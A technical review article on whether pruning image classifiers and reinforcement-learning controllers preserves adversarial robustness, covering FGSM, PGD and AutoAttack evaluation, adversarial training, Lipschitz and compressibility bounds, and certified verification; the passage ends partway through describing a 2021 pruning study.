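# Does pruning a neural network preserve its adversarial robustness?

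## Pruning, attacks and how robustness is measured

Pruning a neural network means removing parameters to make it smaller. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, trace the practice to the late 1980s. They reviewed 81 papers, all but two published since 2010, when networks had begun to get too large for phones and other small devices. Their clearest positive finding was that several methods shrink a network a great deal with little or no loss of accuracy. But nearly all of those papers measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

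Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to stay correct when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to its input. A pruned network could keep its accuracy on ordinary images but become easier to fool. The usual pruning experiment would not reveal this.

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The network VGG16 is a plain stack of thirteen convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers. ResNet18 has eighteen layers and shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) re-tested published pruning methods on a common benchmark, using these datasets and networks partly because earlier papers used them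 most.

### Attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how large the alteration can be. For images, it is usually measured in the max norm, which means the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to ε. Image files commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by as much as 8.

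*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how such small changes can have such a large effect. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs and an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 96m, although no input changes by more than about 3% of its range.

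The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, which training tries to minimize. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then changes every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst perturbation the budget allows on a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation of it on a deep network, because the gradient changes as the input changes.

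Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. After each step, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran both attacks on one CIFAR-10 network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Only the attack changed, so it accounts for the entire ten-point difference between the highest and lowest figures.

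Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed on inputs where that one failed. A weak attack can therefore overestimate robustness by a very large margin. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits on FGSM examples and cut its error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget had no resistance to PGD, because they had overfitted to the narrow range of examples that a one-step attack produces.

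PGD can also fail. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed this to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but its confidence in the winning class then rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to step in.

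Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an input if any one of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters its classification. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it.

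On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version of PGD left robust accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 40.22%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop was more than ten points, and one network with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% fell to zero. AutoAttack has since become the standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that lists more than 120 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These results are still upper limits on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

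Removing weights can change the scale of a network's outputs, so a pruned network might score better under plain PGD than it did before pruning without being any more robust.

### Training against attack

The most dependable defence is adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

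The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, for each batch, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on every image and then updates the weights on the attacked images. The loss on attacked inputs is the adversarial loss, and its gradient is the adversarial gradient. The trainer computes this gradient as if the attacked images did not depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

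*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a weighted penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Increasing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 raised a ResNet18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

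Mądry and colleagues also argued that robust classification should need a larger network, because a boundary that keeps a margin around every training image has to be more intricate than one that only separates the images. They started with a digit classifier that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same class for every image, even though ordinary training worked on them. Pruning also reduces capacity, so this result is a reason to suspect that pruning harms robustness. The evidence is limited, though, because a pruned network usually inherits weights from a large one that has already learned the task, while the small networks in this experiment were trained from scratch.

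### Pruning as a search for a mask

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one for each of the network's p weights. Multiplying weights and mask entry by entry, θ ⊙ m, sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest alone. At a sparsity of s the mask may contain at most k = p(1 − s) ones, rounded down, so 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Piras and colleagues state pruning as the search for the mask that minimises the loss over the n training examples:

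$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta \odot m, x_i, y_i)$$

The symbol ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask. Pruning for robustness needs a single change, which is to put the adversarial loss in place of the ordinary one:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta \odot m, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a network of useful size. For a single layer with 36,864 weights at 90% sparsity, the number of possible masks has more than 5,000 digits. Gradient descent cannot search these masks directly, because each mask entry must be either 0 or 1. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) notes that finding the best mask and the best weights together is NP-complete even for simple least-squares problems, so no efficient general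 method is known. Including attacks requires even more computation, because the worst δ for one mask is generally not the worst for another, and every candidate mask therefore needs its own attack.

Choosing the mask is the hard part of pruning. *Thanos* (2025), on pruning language models, points out that for a single linear layer with a fixed mask, the best remaining weights can be found by ordinary least squares. Most methods therefore choose the mask with a rule that takes little compute, then adjust the remaining weights.

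The simplest rule is magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero on the assumption that they contribute least. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, built the standard three-step procedure around it. They trained the network fully, removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, and then trained the remaining weights further from their existing values, a step now called fine-tuning. On AlexNet, an early image classifier with 61 million weights, they could remove half the weights without losing accuracy, even with no fine-tuning. Alternating pruning and fine-tuning several times reduced the total to 6.7 million, again with no loss of accuracy.

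To make the pruned network robust, researchers usually use adversarial training in the first and third steps. The second step is harder to adapt because magnitude pruning doesn't use the clean or adversarial loss. It removes a small weight that matters only on attacked images along with the other small weights.

### What actually gets smaller

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or channels. In a convolutional layer, each filter takes all the input channels as input and produces one output channel, and a 3×3 filter has nine weights per input channel. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels therefore has 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights, excluding biases.

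*Structured Pruning of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains that removing a channel removes the filter that produced it and all the weights in the next layer that take it as input. If pruning halves the channels throughout a network, the example layer loses half its inputs and half its outputs. It keeps 3 × 3 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, so removing 50% of the channels removes 75% of the layer's weights.

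| Version of the layer | Non-zero weights | Multiplications per output position with ordinary dense code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dense, 64 channels in and 64 out | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Half the output channels removed | 18,432 | 18,432 |
| Half the input and half the output channels removed | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| 75% of single weights removed | 9,216 | 36,864 |

The last row shows the drawback of unstructured pruning. The layer keeps its shape and ordinary code still multiplies by the zeros, so running it faster requires special software or hardware. Li, Kadav and Durdanovic (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, removed whole filters for this reason. They cut the computation of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 by up to 34% using standard libraries, and retraining brought accuracy back close to the original.

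The share of weights left after pruning can differ from the share of multiplications left. Han and colleagues pruned the large ImageNet version of VGG16 to 7.5% of its weights, but it still needed 21% of its operations. One fully connected layer held 103 million of the network's 138 million weights but accounted for less than 1% of its arithmetic. Pruning removed 96% of that layer's weights, which saved a lot of storage but very little computation. According to Blalock and colleagues, both counts are only rough guides to the time, memory and power a real device uses.

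*A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) found that some papers define the compression ratio as original weights divided by remaining weights, while others use the inverse.

### What it means to preserve robustness

A pruned network preserves robustness if its robust accuracy stays close to that of its dense parent under the same attack and perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues measured the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of the dense ResNet18 networks that several published methods start from, and found values from 43.50% to 49.48%. A method that starts from the most robust of these parents can lose five points and still score higher than another method's unpruned parent. Ranking pruned networks by their final robust accuracy helps in choosing which one to use, but it mixes the effect of pruning with the quality of the earlier training.

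The comparison should also include clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues split a network's error under attack into inputs it misclassifies even without an attack and inputs it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Pruning can increase either kind of error. If clean and robust accuracy both fall by three points, the network may just have become a worse classifier. If only robust accuracy falls, an attacker can change more of the network's correct answers.

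Testing whether pruning preserves robustness also requires an unpruned network that has some robustness. Mądry and colleagues used standard training to bring a digit classifier to 99.2% clean accuracy, and an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. If a pruned copy also scored 6.4% under that attack, the match would be little evidence that pruning preserves robustness.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) argues that pruning can create robustness that was not there before, in controllers for simulated walking robots when an attacker tampers with what the controller observes. It proves that pruning steadily improves certified robustness, a guaranteed limit on the damage an attack can do. But a network can have this guarantee and still perform poorly. A network with every weight removed gives the same output whatever the attacker does, and is useless. In the experiments,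 pruning helped only up to a point. For the hopper robot, robustness rose until about 40% pruning, after which the loss of ordinary performance outweighed the gain. For the walker2d robot, it rose at first and collapsed beyond 50%.

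## Theory: what removing weights does to a network's sensitivity

The proof about walking robots uses a limit on how much a change in a network's input can change its output. Other researchers use the same kind of limit to argue nearly the opposite, that networks that are easy to prune are also easy to attack. Most of the apparent disagreement arises because the two arguments compare different pairs of networks.

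### Sensitivity and margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If a network has a constant of 50 and an attacker changes every input value by at most 0.03, no output score can change by more than 1.5. A local Lipschitz constant covers only the inputs near a particular image and can be much smaller.

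For a single layer with weight matrix W, the constant is an operator norm, the largest factor by which multiplying by W can stretch a vector. Its value depends on how one measures length. For max-norm attacks it is ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, where each row holds the weights going into one neuron. (In the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, mn is this sum for one row.) For attacks that limit Euclidean distance, it is the spectral norm, ‖W‖₂, which is the largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖F, is the square root of the sum of squared weights, so it measures their overall size, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm.

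The ReLU activation replaces negative values with zero and never moves two values further apart. The product of the layers' operator norms is therefore an upper bound on a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant. This bound is usually much too high, because it is reached only if each layer stretches most in the direction in which the previous layer pushed the signal. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers, as *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) notes.

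Sensitivity matters only in relation to the margin, which is the lead of the winning class over the others. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, start from a known guarantee that the predicted class c cannot change as long as the perturbation δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\| \le \min_{k \ne c} \frac{g_c(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k}$$

Here g_k(x) is the score for class k, and L_k is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. If the lead is 2 and L_k is 50, no change smaller than 0.04, or about 10/255, can alter the prediction. If pruning halves L_k to 25 but cuts the lead to 0.5, the guaranteed distance drops to 0.02 even though the network is half as sensitive.

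Robust training tends to lower a network's Lipschitz constant. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives nearly exact constants for small digit classifiers and reports that two robust training procedures reduced them significantly.

### Why concentrated weights are a risk

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, argue that what makes a network easy to compress also makes it vulnerable. They consider structured pruning and low-rank approximation, which keeps only the largest singular values of a weight matrix. Their definition of compressibility applies to any list of numbers v. Keep the k largest entries, set the others to zero and call the result v₍k₎. The list is compressible with error τ if

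$$\frac{\|v - v_{(k)}\|_q}{\|v\|_q} \le \tau$$

With q = 1, τ is the share of the total magnitude that the discarded entries held. In the paper's example, keeping only the two largest entries of either (10, 2, 1, 1) or (6, 6, 1, 1) gives τ = 2/14. The lists differ in their spread β, which measures how far the k-th entry falls below the largest and is 0.8 for the first list and 0 for the second.

If v lists the row sums of a weight matrix, compressibility means that a few neurons dominate and the rest can go. If v lists the singular values, it means that the matrix is close to low-rank. The main theorem limits the operator norm of an h × h matrix in each case, taking τ as the exact share lost:

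$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{hr}+h\tau_r}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

$$\|W\|_2 \le \frac{1-\tau}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

In the first formula, r is the number of dominant weights in each row and τ_r is the error from dropping the others, measured with q = 2. Both limits rise when fewer rows or singular values dominate, when the rest make up less of the total, or when the dominant ones are more unequal. The Frobenius norm appears separately because multiplying every weight by a constant changes sensitivity but not compressibility.

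Small matrices show the effect. The three below have the same Frobenius norm, so only the arrangement of the weights differs.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Maximum row sum | Spectral norm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]], the identity | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| [[1.41, 0], [0, 0]] | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

Moving all the weight into one row raises the maximum row sum from 1 to 1.41, and spreading the weight along that row raises the sum to 2. Zeros scattered within rows therefore help against max-norm attacks, but concentrating the weight in a few rows hurts.

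An upper limit on a norm can rise without the norm itself rising. For the second matrix, the theorem's upper limit is 2, but the true norm is 1.41. Barsbey and colleagues therefore prove lower limits too. If a matrix has exactly k non-zero singular values, its spectral norm is at least ‖W‖F/√k. Going from 100 non-zero singular values to 4 at a fixed Frobenius norm raises this lower limit fivefold.

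For a whole network, they multiply the layer limits together and then by alignment terms of at most 1. These terms correct for the fact that a direction which one layer amplifies may be one that the next layer ignores. With two classes and the logistic loss, the result limits the damage an attack can do:

$$\text{adversarial loss} \le \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon \, \hat{L} \, \|C\|$$

L̂ is the limit on the network up to its last layer, and C holds the weights of that last layer. To test the formula, Barsbey and colleagues trained small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying the rank of the hidden layers. The formula's limit had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between adversarial and clean loss, but was about ten times as large. It ranked these networks well but would have been a poor estimate of the gap for any one of them.

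### Experiments on compressible networks

Most of their experiments compare unpruned networks that training made compressible to different degrees. The simplest experiment used a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 400 neurons. They penalised the sum of the singular values while holding the Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, the network tolerated the removal of more singular values, but its robust accuracy dropped sharply.

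In the same study, across 100 images, attacks on an ordinary network used all of the first 20 singular directions, while attacks on a compressible network concentrated on a few strong ones. In one example, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack with access only to the network's output scores took about 200 steps to find the vulnerable directions.

The effect appeared in fully connected networks, ResNet18, VGG16, a wide ResNet and transformers. Networks without full adversarial training were attacked using a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically, with a max-norm budget of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255. The usual budget would have hidden any difference. A vision transformer (ViT) trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images kept 11.1% accuracy at 2/255 and none at 8/255. When attacked images made up half of each training batch, it kept 51.0% at 2/255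 and 17.9% at 8/255.

The clearest numbers come from two pretrained transformers, a ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer fine-tuned on SVHN. During fine-tuning, a penalty pushed whole rows of weights towards zero.

| Penalty strength | ViT clean accuracy | ViT robust accuracy | Swin clean accuracy | Swin robust accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
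| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are the stronger evidence, because robust accuracy fell by 30 points while clean accuracy fell by only 1.4. The ViT also got worse at classifying clean images, which could explain some of its drop in robust accuracy. A light penalty did little harm in either network.

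Barsbey and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarial training at the full budget of 8/255, using attacked images for half of each batch. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy throughout, but robust accuracy still declined with compressibility in much the same way. They then pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and one trained to be compressible. The compressible network never matched the unpruned ordinary one, however many filters they removed. But the ordinary network lost accuracy much faster with pruning, and the compressible one eventually overtook it on both clean and robust accuracy. The same pattern held after fine-tuning, so someone who has to prune heavily may prefer the network that started out less robust.

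Larger weights can also make a network vulnerable, so the researchers separated this effect from that of compressibility by testing universal perturbations, single patterns that fool the network on many images. Raising the weights' Frobenius norm made a network easier to attack one image at a time but not with a universal perturbation. Raising compressibility made both kinds of attack easier, as one would expect if the network is vulnerable along the same few directions for every input.

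However, a standard version of the row penalty slightly improved ResNet18's robustness at very low strength, because it also shrank the weights overall. A penalty on individual weights, which encourages unstructured sparsity, offset some of the damage from row concentration under max-norm attacks, but not the damage from singular-value concentration under Euclidean attacks. This fits the theorem, where the number of dominant weights per row appears only in the first formula.

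### A bound that pruning can only lower

Each robot controller in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* is a policy, a network that learns by reinforcement learning which actions collect the most reward. The attacker's budget for each observation is ε. The proof covers feedforward networks that output either the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, with fixed variance, or probabilities for a set of discrete actions. It limits the value an attack can take away, starting from any state s:

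$$V(s) - V_{\text{attacked}}(s) \le \alpha \, c \, \tilde{L} \, \varepsilon$$

The constant α depends on the size of the rewards and on how heavily the agent discounts future ones, and c depends on the type of policy. For activations such as ReLU, L̃ is a product over the layers:

$$\tilde{L} = \prod_{\ell} \min\left\{ \|W_\ell\|_F, \; \sqrt{\|W_\ell\|_1 \|W_\ell\|_\infty} \right\}$$

‖W‖₁ is the maximum column sum of absolute weights. Every norm in this formula adds up absolute or squared weights, so setting a weight to zero can never increase the norm, and the whole theorem follows from this. The spectral norm would give a tighter limit, but the proof does not use it because pruning can increase it. The paper also derives a tighter limit from the network's local behaviour, but pruning can raise that limit too.

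The certificate is too loose to guarantee anything for the policies in the experiments. At their discount factor of 0.99, α is 19,802 times the largest possible reward, while no attack could reduce the discounted return by more than 200 times that reward. For the hopper robot's settings, the certificate is informative only if L̃ is below about 0.034. A single random 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix, as wide as the hidden layers, has a spectral norm of 1 but contributes about 14 to L̃. Pruning lowers the certificate, but it remains uninformative.

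A second theorem bounds a pruned policy's shortfall under attack by the sum of three terms: the unpruned policy's shortfall without attack, a loss from changing the weights, and the robustness term above. As the size of the removed weights grows, the second term grows and the third shrinks, so the best sparsity is at an intermediate level. This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests.

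The experiments compare a dense network with four pruning strategies, which remove weights at random, by magnitude, by magnitude with gradients that also update the removed weights, or by a saliency score that estimates from gradients how much each weight matters. Pruning begins after the first quarter of training and continues gradually while the policy learns. Four attacks alter the agent's observations. The first shifts them at random, the second shifts them towards states with low value under the agent's own estimate, and the third chooses shifts to change the action distribution as much as possible. The fourth, Robust Sarsa, learns its own estimate of the value of actions and uses it to steer the agent towards bad ones.

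The table gives the average return under attack relative to the dense policy, at the sparsity with the best combined clean and attacked performance. The dense policy had already been trained for robustness.

| Pruning rule | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Magnitude | 1.26 at 30% | 1.24 at 70% | 1.23 at 90% |
| Magnitude, removed weights still updated | 1.22 at 90% | 0.90 at 70% | 1.28 at 50% |
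| Saliency | 1.28 at 85% | 1.13 at 30% | 1.26 at 85% |
| Random | 1.33 at 90% | 1.37 at 30% | 1.35 at 85% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are above 1, which supports the idea that pruning can help these controllers. However, choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results makes every pruning rule look better than it is. Random pruning has the highest figure for all three robots, although the paper describes it as the least reliable method. At sparsities chosen separately for each attack, the worst of the five training runs fell below the dense baseline in seven of the twelve combinations, and for walker2d under one rule it reached only 22% of the baseline. In the hopper, gains were largest against the action-changing attack and Robust Sarsa, and smaller and less consistent against the value-guided attack.

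### Do the two results conflict?

The theorems are consistent because they compare different things. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* compares a fixed set of weights with the same weights after some are set to zero. Barsbey and colleagues compare separately trained networks, with the overall size of the weights held fixed or accounted for. Setting the second row of the 2×2 identity matrix to zero gives [[1, 0], [0, 0]], whose maximum row sum is still 1. That sum rises to 1.41 only if the remaining weight grows enough to restore the original Frobenius norm. Training after pruning can cause this growth, so *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* limits its guarantee to the pruning step.

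Even for fixed weights, pruning can lower a bound on sensitivity while raising the sensitivity itself. The most that a layer can stretch a Euclidean perturbation is its spectral norm, which is 1.41 for the weight matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. Setting the last entry to zero raises this to 1.62, because the two rows were perpendicular and now partly point the same way. The Frobenius norm falls from 2 to 1.73 and the maximum row sum stays at 2, so the bound in the reinforcement-learning paper goes down.

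Removing whole rows or columns cannot raise a layer's spectral norm, so structured pruning avoids this problem. It can still make the whole network more sensitive. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x), and the output is the first minus 0.9 times the second. The second neuron cancels most of the first, so the output changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of change in x. Pruning the second neuron removes this cancellation, which layer norms do not measure. The output can then change by 1, ten times as much, even though the product of the layers' maximum row sums falls from 1.9 to 1.

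Neither paper's bound includes the margin, which pruning can also shrink.

### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Guo and colleagues made an early theoretical case that some sparsity helps and too much hurts. For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, they showed that accuracy under FGSM has an upper limit proportional to

$$\frac{w^\top(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-})}{\varepsilon \, \|w\|_1}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of absolute weights. Sparse weights can keep that sum small while still separating the classes. For Euclidean attacks the denominator is the Euclidean length of w instead, which gives no particular reason to prefer sparsity. Their experiments with linear digit classifiers agreed on both points.

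For deep ReLU networks, an upper limit on the expected local Lipschitz constant provably falls as sparsity rises if each weight is removed independently at random. In the proof, it falls because pruning may switch off every neuron in the last hidden layer, after which the output no longer responds to small changes in the input. At moderate sparsity, the guaranteed reduction is tiny. For example, at 90% sparsity, a neuron with 300 inputs loses all of them with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. The theorem also assumes random pruning, which practical methods don't use.

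Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. On networks without adversarial training, including LeNet digit classifiers and a ResNet with 32 layers, robustness rose with gradual magnitude pruning up to a threshold and then fell. It often began to fall before clean accuracy did. They also tested two heavily compressed digit classifiers that were already available online:

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | Average Euclidean change needed to fool it |
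|---|---:|---:|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100, 98.2% sparsity | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5, 99.1% sparsity | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The compressed LeNet-300-100 looks more robust under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The last column shows the DeepFool results. None of the attacks was multi-step PGD in the max norm, so the reported gains against max-norm attacks were measured only with one-step methods, which often overestimate robustness.

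Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, offer an explanation for the fall at high sparsity. The condition number of a matrix, κ, is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It limits how much the matrix can magnify a relative error:

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \le \kappa(W) \, \frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|}$$

Heavy unstructured pruning can leave a row or column with nothing but zeros, which makes κ infinite. In their account, moderate pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, and beyond some point the rising condition number outweighs the benefit. Their theorem connects the two quantities as

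$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{L}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W)$$

The inequality supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The derivation treats the network as a single linear map. For such a map, L is already at most 2‖W‖, and κ is never below 1, so the inequality holds whether or not κ is related to robustness. A large condition number also need not mean a large Lipschitz constant. The matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0.01]] has a condition number of 100 but does not amplify any input.

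The idea makes more sense in terms of the margin. If the information that separates two classes lies along the second direction of that matrix, the layer shrinks it a hundredfold but passes a perturbation along the first direction at full strength. The correct class's lead then shrinks relative to the change an attacker can cause, even though the Lipschitz constant does not rise. Feng and colleagues added penalties on the condition number and the size of the weights to adversarial training, and report better robustness at high pruning rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The condition number is therefore useful to control, although the theorem does not establish it as the cause.

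### Certified accuracy after pruning

A verifier tries to prove, for each image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's prediction. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof. True robust accuracy is at least the verified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

*Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why pruning should make verification easier. The first is that removing weights narrows the intervals that the simplest verifiers track for every value in the network. If the inputs to a layer can vary by amounts r around their centres, its outputs can vary by |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute weights. The second is that pruning can reduce the number of unstable neurons, those whose input interval includes both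 negative and positive values. The verifier has to treat an unstable ReLU neuron as two cases or replace it with a loose approximation, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

They trained a seven-layer network, pruned it over as many as 16 rounds, and after each round reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with adversarial training and magnitude pruning, the results were:

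| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy | Verification time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dense | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 s |
| 97% sparsity in the convolutional layers | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 s |

Pruning raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 23.5% and lowered accuracy under attack from 68.6% to 55.4%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, so the pruned network could be more robust than the dense one or much less robust. Pruning made the network's behaviour easier to verify, but a better bound does not by itself show that attacks would succeed less often. Li and colleagues recognised the trade-off and attributed it to unstable neurons. A network without such neurons is easy to verify, but it is a linear function and cannot classify photographs well.

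Certified training, which optimises the verifier's bounds directly, gave better results. Magnitude pruning that left 13% of the weights raised verified accuracy from 43.0% to 50.1% and clean accuracy from 54.1% to 61.0%. Adding a penalty on unstable neurons raised these to 51.2% and 62.2%. This is the best evidence that pruning can improve verified accuracy without reducing clean accuracy, but the experiment was small. The network was the largest that the verifier could handle in 24 gigabytes of memory. The test used 200 images, so sampling error alone is about 3.5 points, and the researchers chose the best sparsity on those same images.

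The gain was much smaller at the standard budget of 8/255, where the best method raised verified accuracy from 29.3% to 31.5%. On SVHN, with a different network and a single round of magnitude pruning followed by fine-tuning, verified accuracy rose from 49.0% to 49.5% at 90% sparsity but fell to 45.6% at 95%.

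## Experiments on networks that were never trained against attack

Verifiers can handle only small networks, so most researchers attack the pruned network and count its mistakes. The simplest experiment starts from a network with ordinary training. If pruning alone made it robust, its owner could skip adversarial training. Published results range from gains of more than 30 points to losses of more than 20.

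### Light pruning and a one-step attack

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, argued that pruning is itself a defence. They removed a tenth of the filters from a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for 200 epochs on clean images only. Its accuracy under an FGSM attack at 8/255 rose from 21.6% to 25.3%, and its clean accuracy rose by 0.6 points. The best of five rules for choosing which filters to remove raised accuracy under FGSM by 4.29 points.

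Other networks gained less. MobileNetV2, a compact network, gained between 0.6 and 1.4 points, and VGG16 lost 2.2 points even though its clean accuracy improved. Jordao and Pedrini also removed filters one at a time without fine-tuning, and counted any increase in accuracy under FGSM, however small. About 80% of these removals raised it when they allowed a loss of up to one point of clean accuracy, but only 8% did when they allowed no loss.

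FGSM takes a single step, so these gains might not hold up under a stronger attack. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) point out in their review of the field, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, that Jordao and Pedrini did not try PGD. Even under FGSM, the pruned ResNet56 misclassified about three out of four images.

### Stronger attacks and higher sparsity

Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021), in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, ran a much broader test. They pruned four networks with nine methods, which removed single weights, kernels (the parts of a filter that each read one input channel) or whole filters, either at random or by magnitude. In each round they removed half of the remaining weights and retrained the network until it stopped improving. They repeated everything with five random seeds and always computed the attack on the pruned network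 itself.

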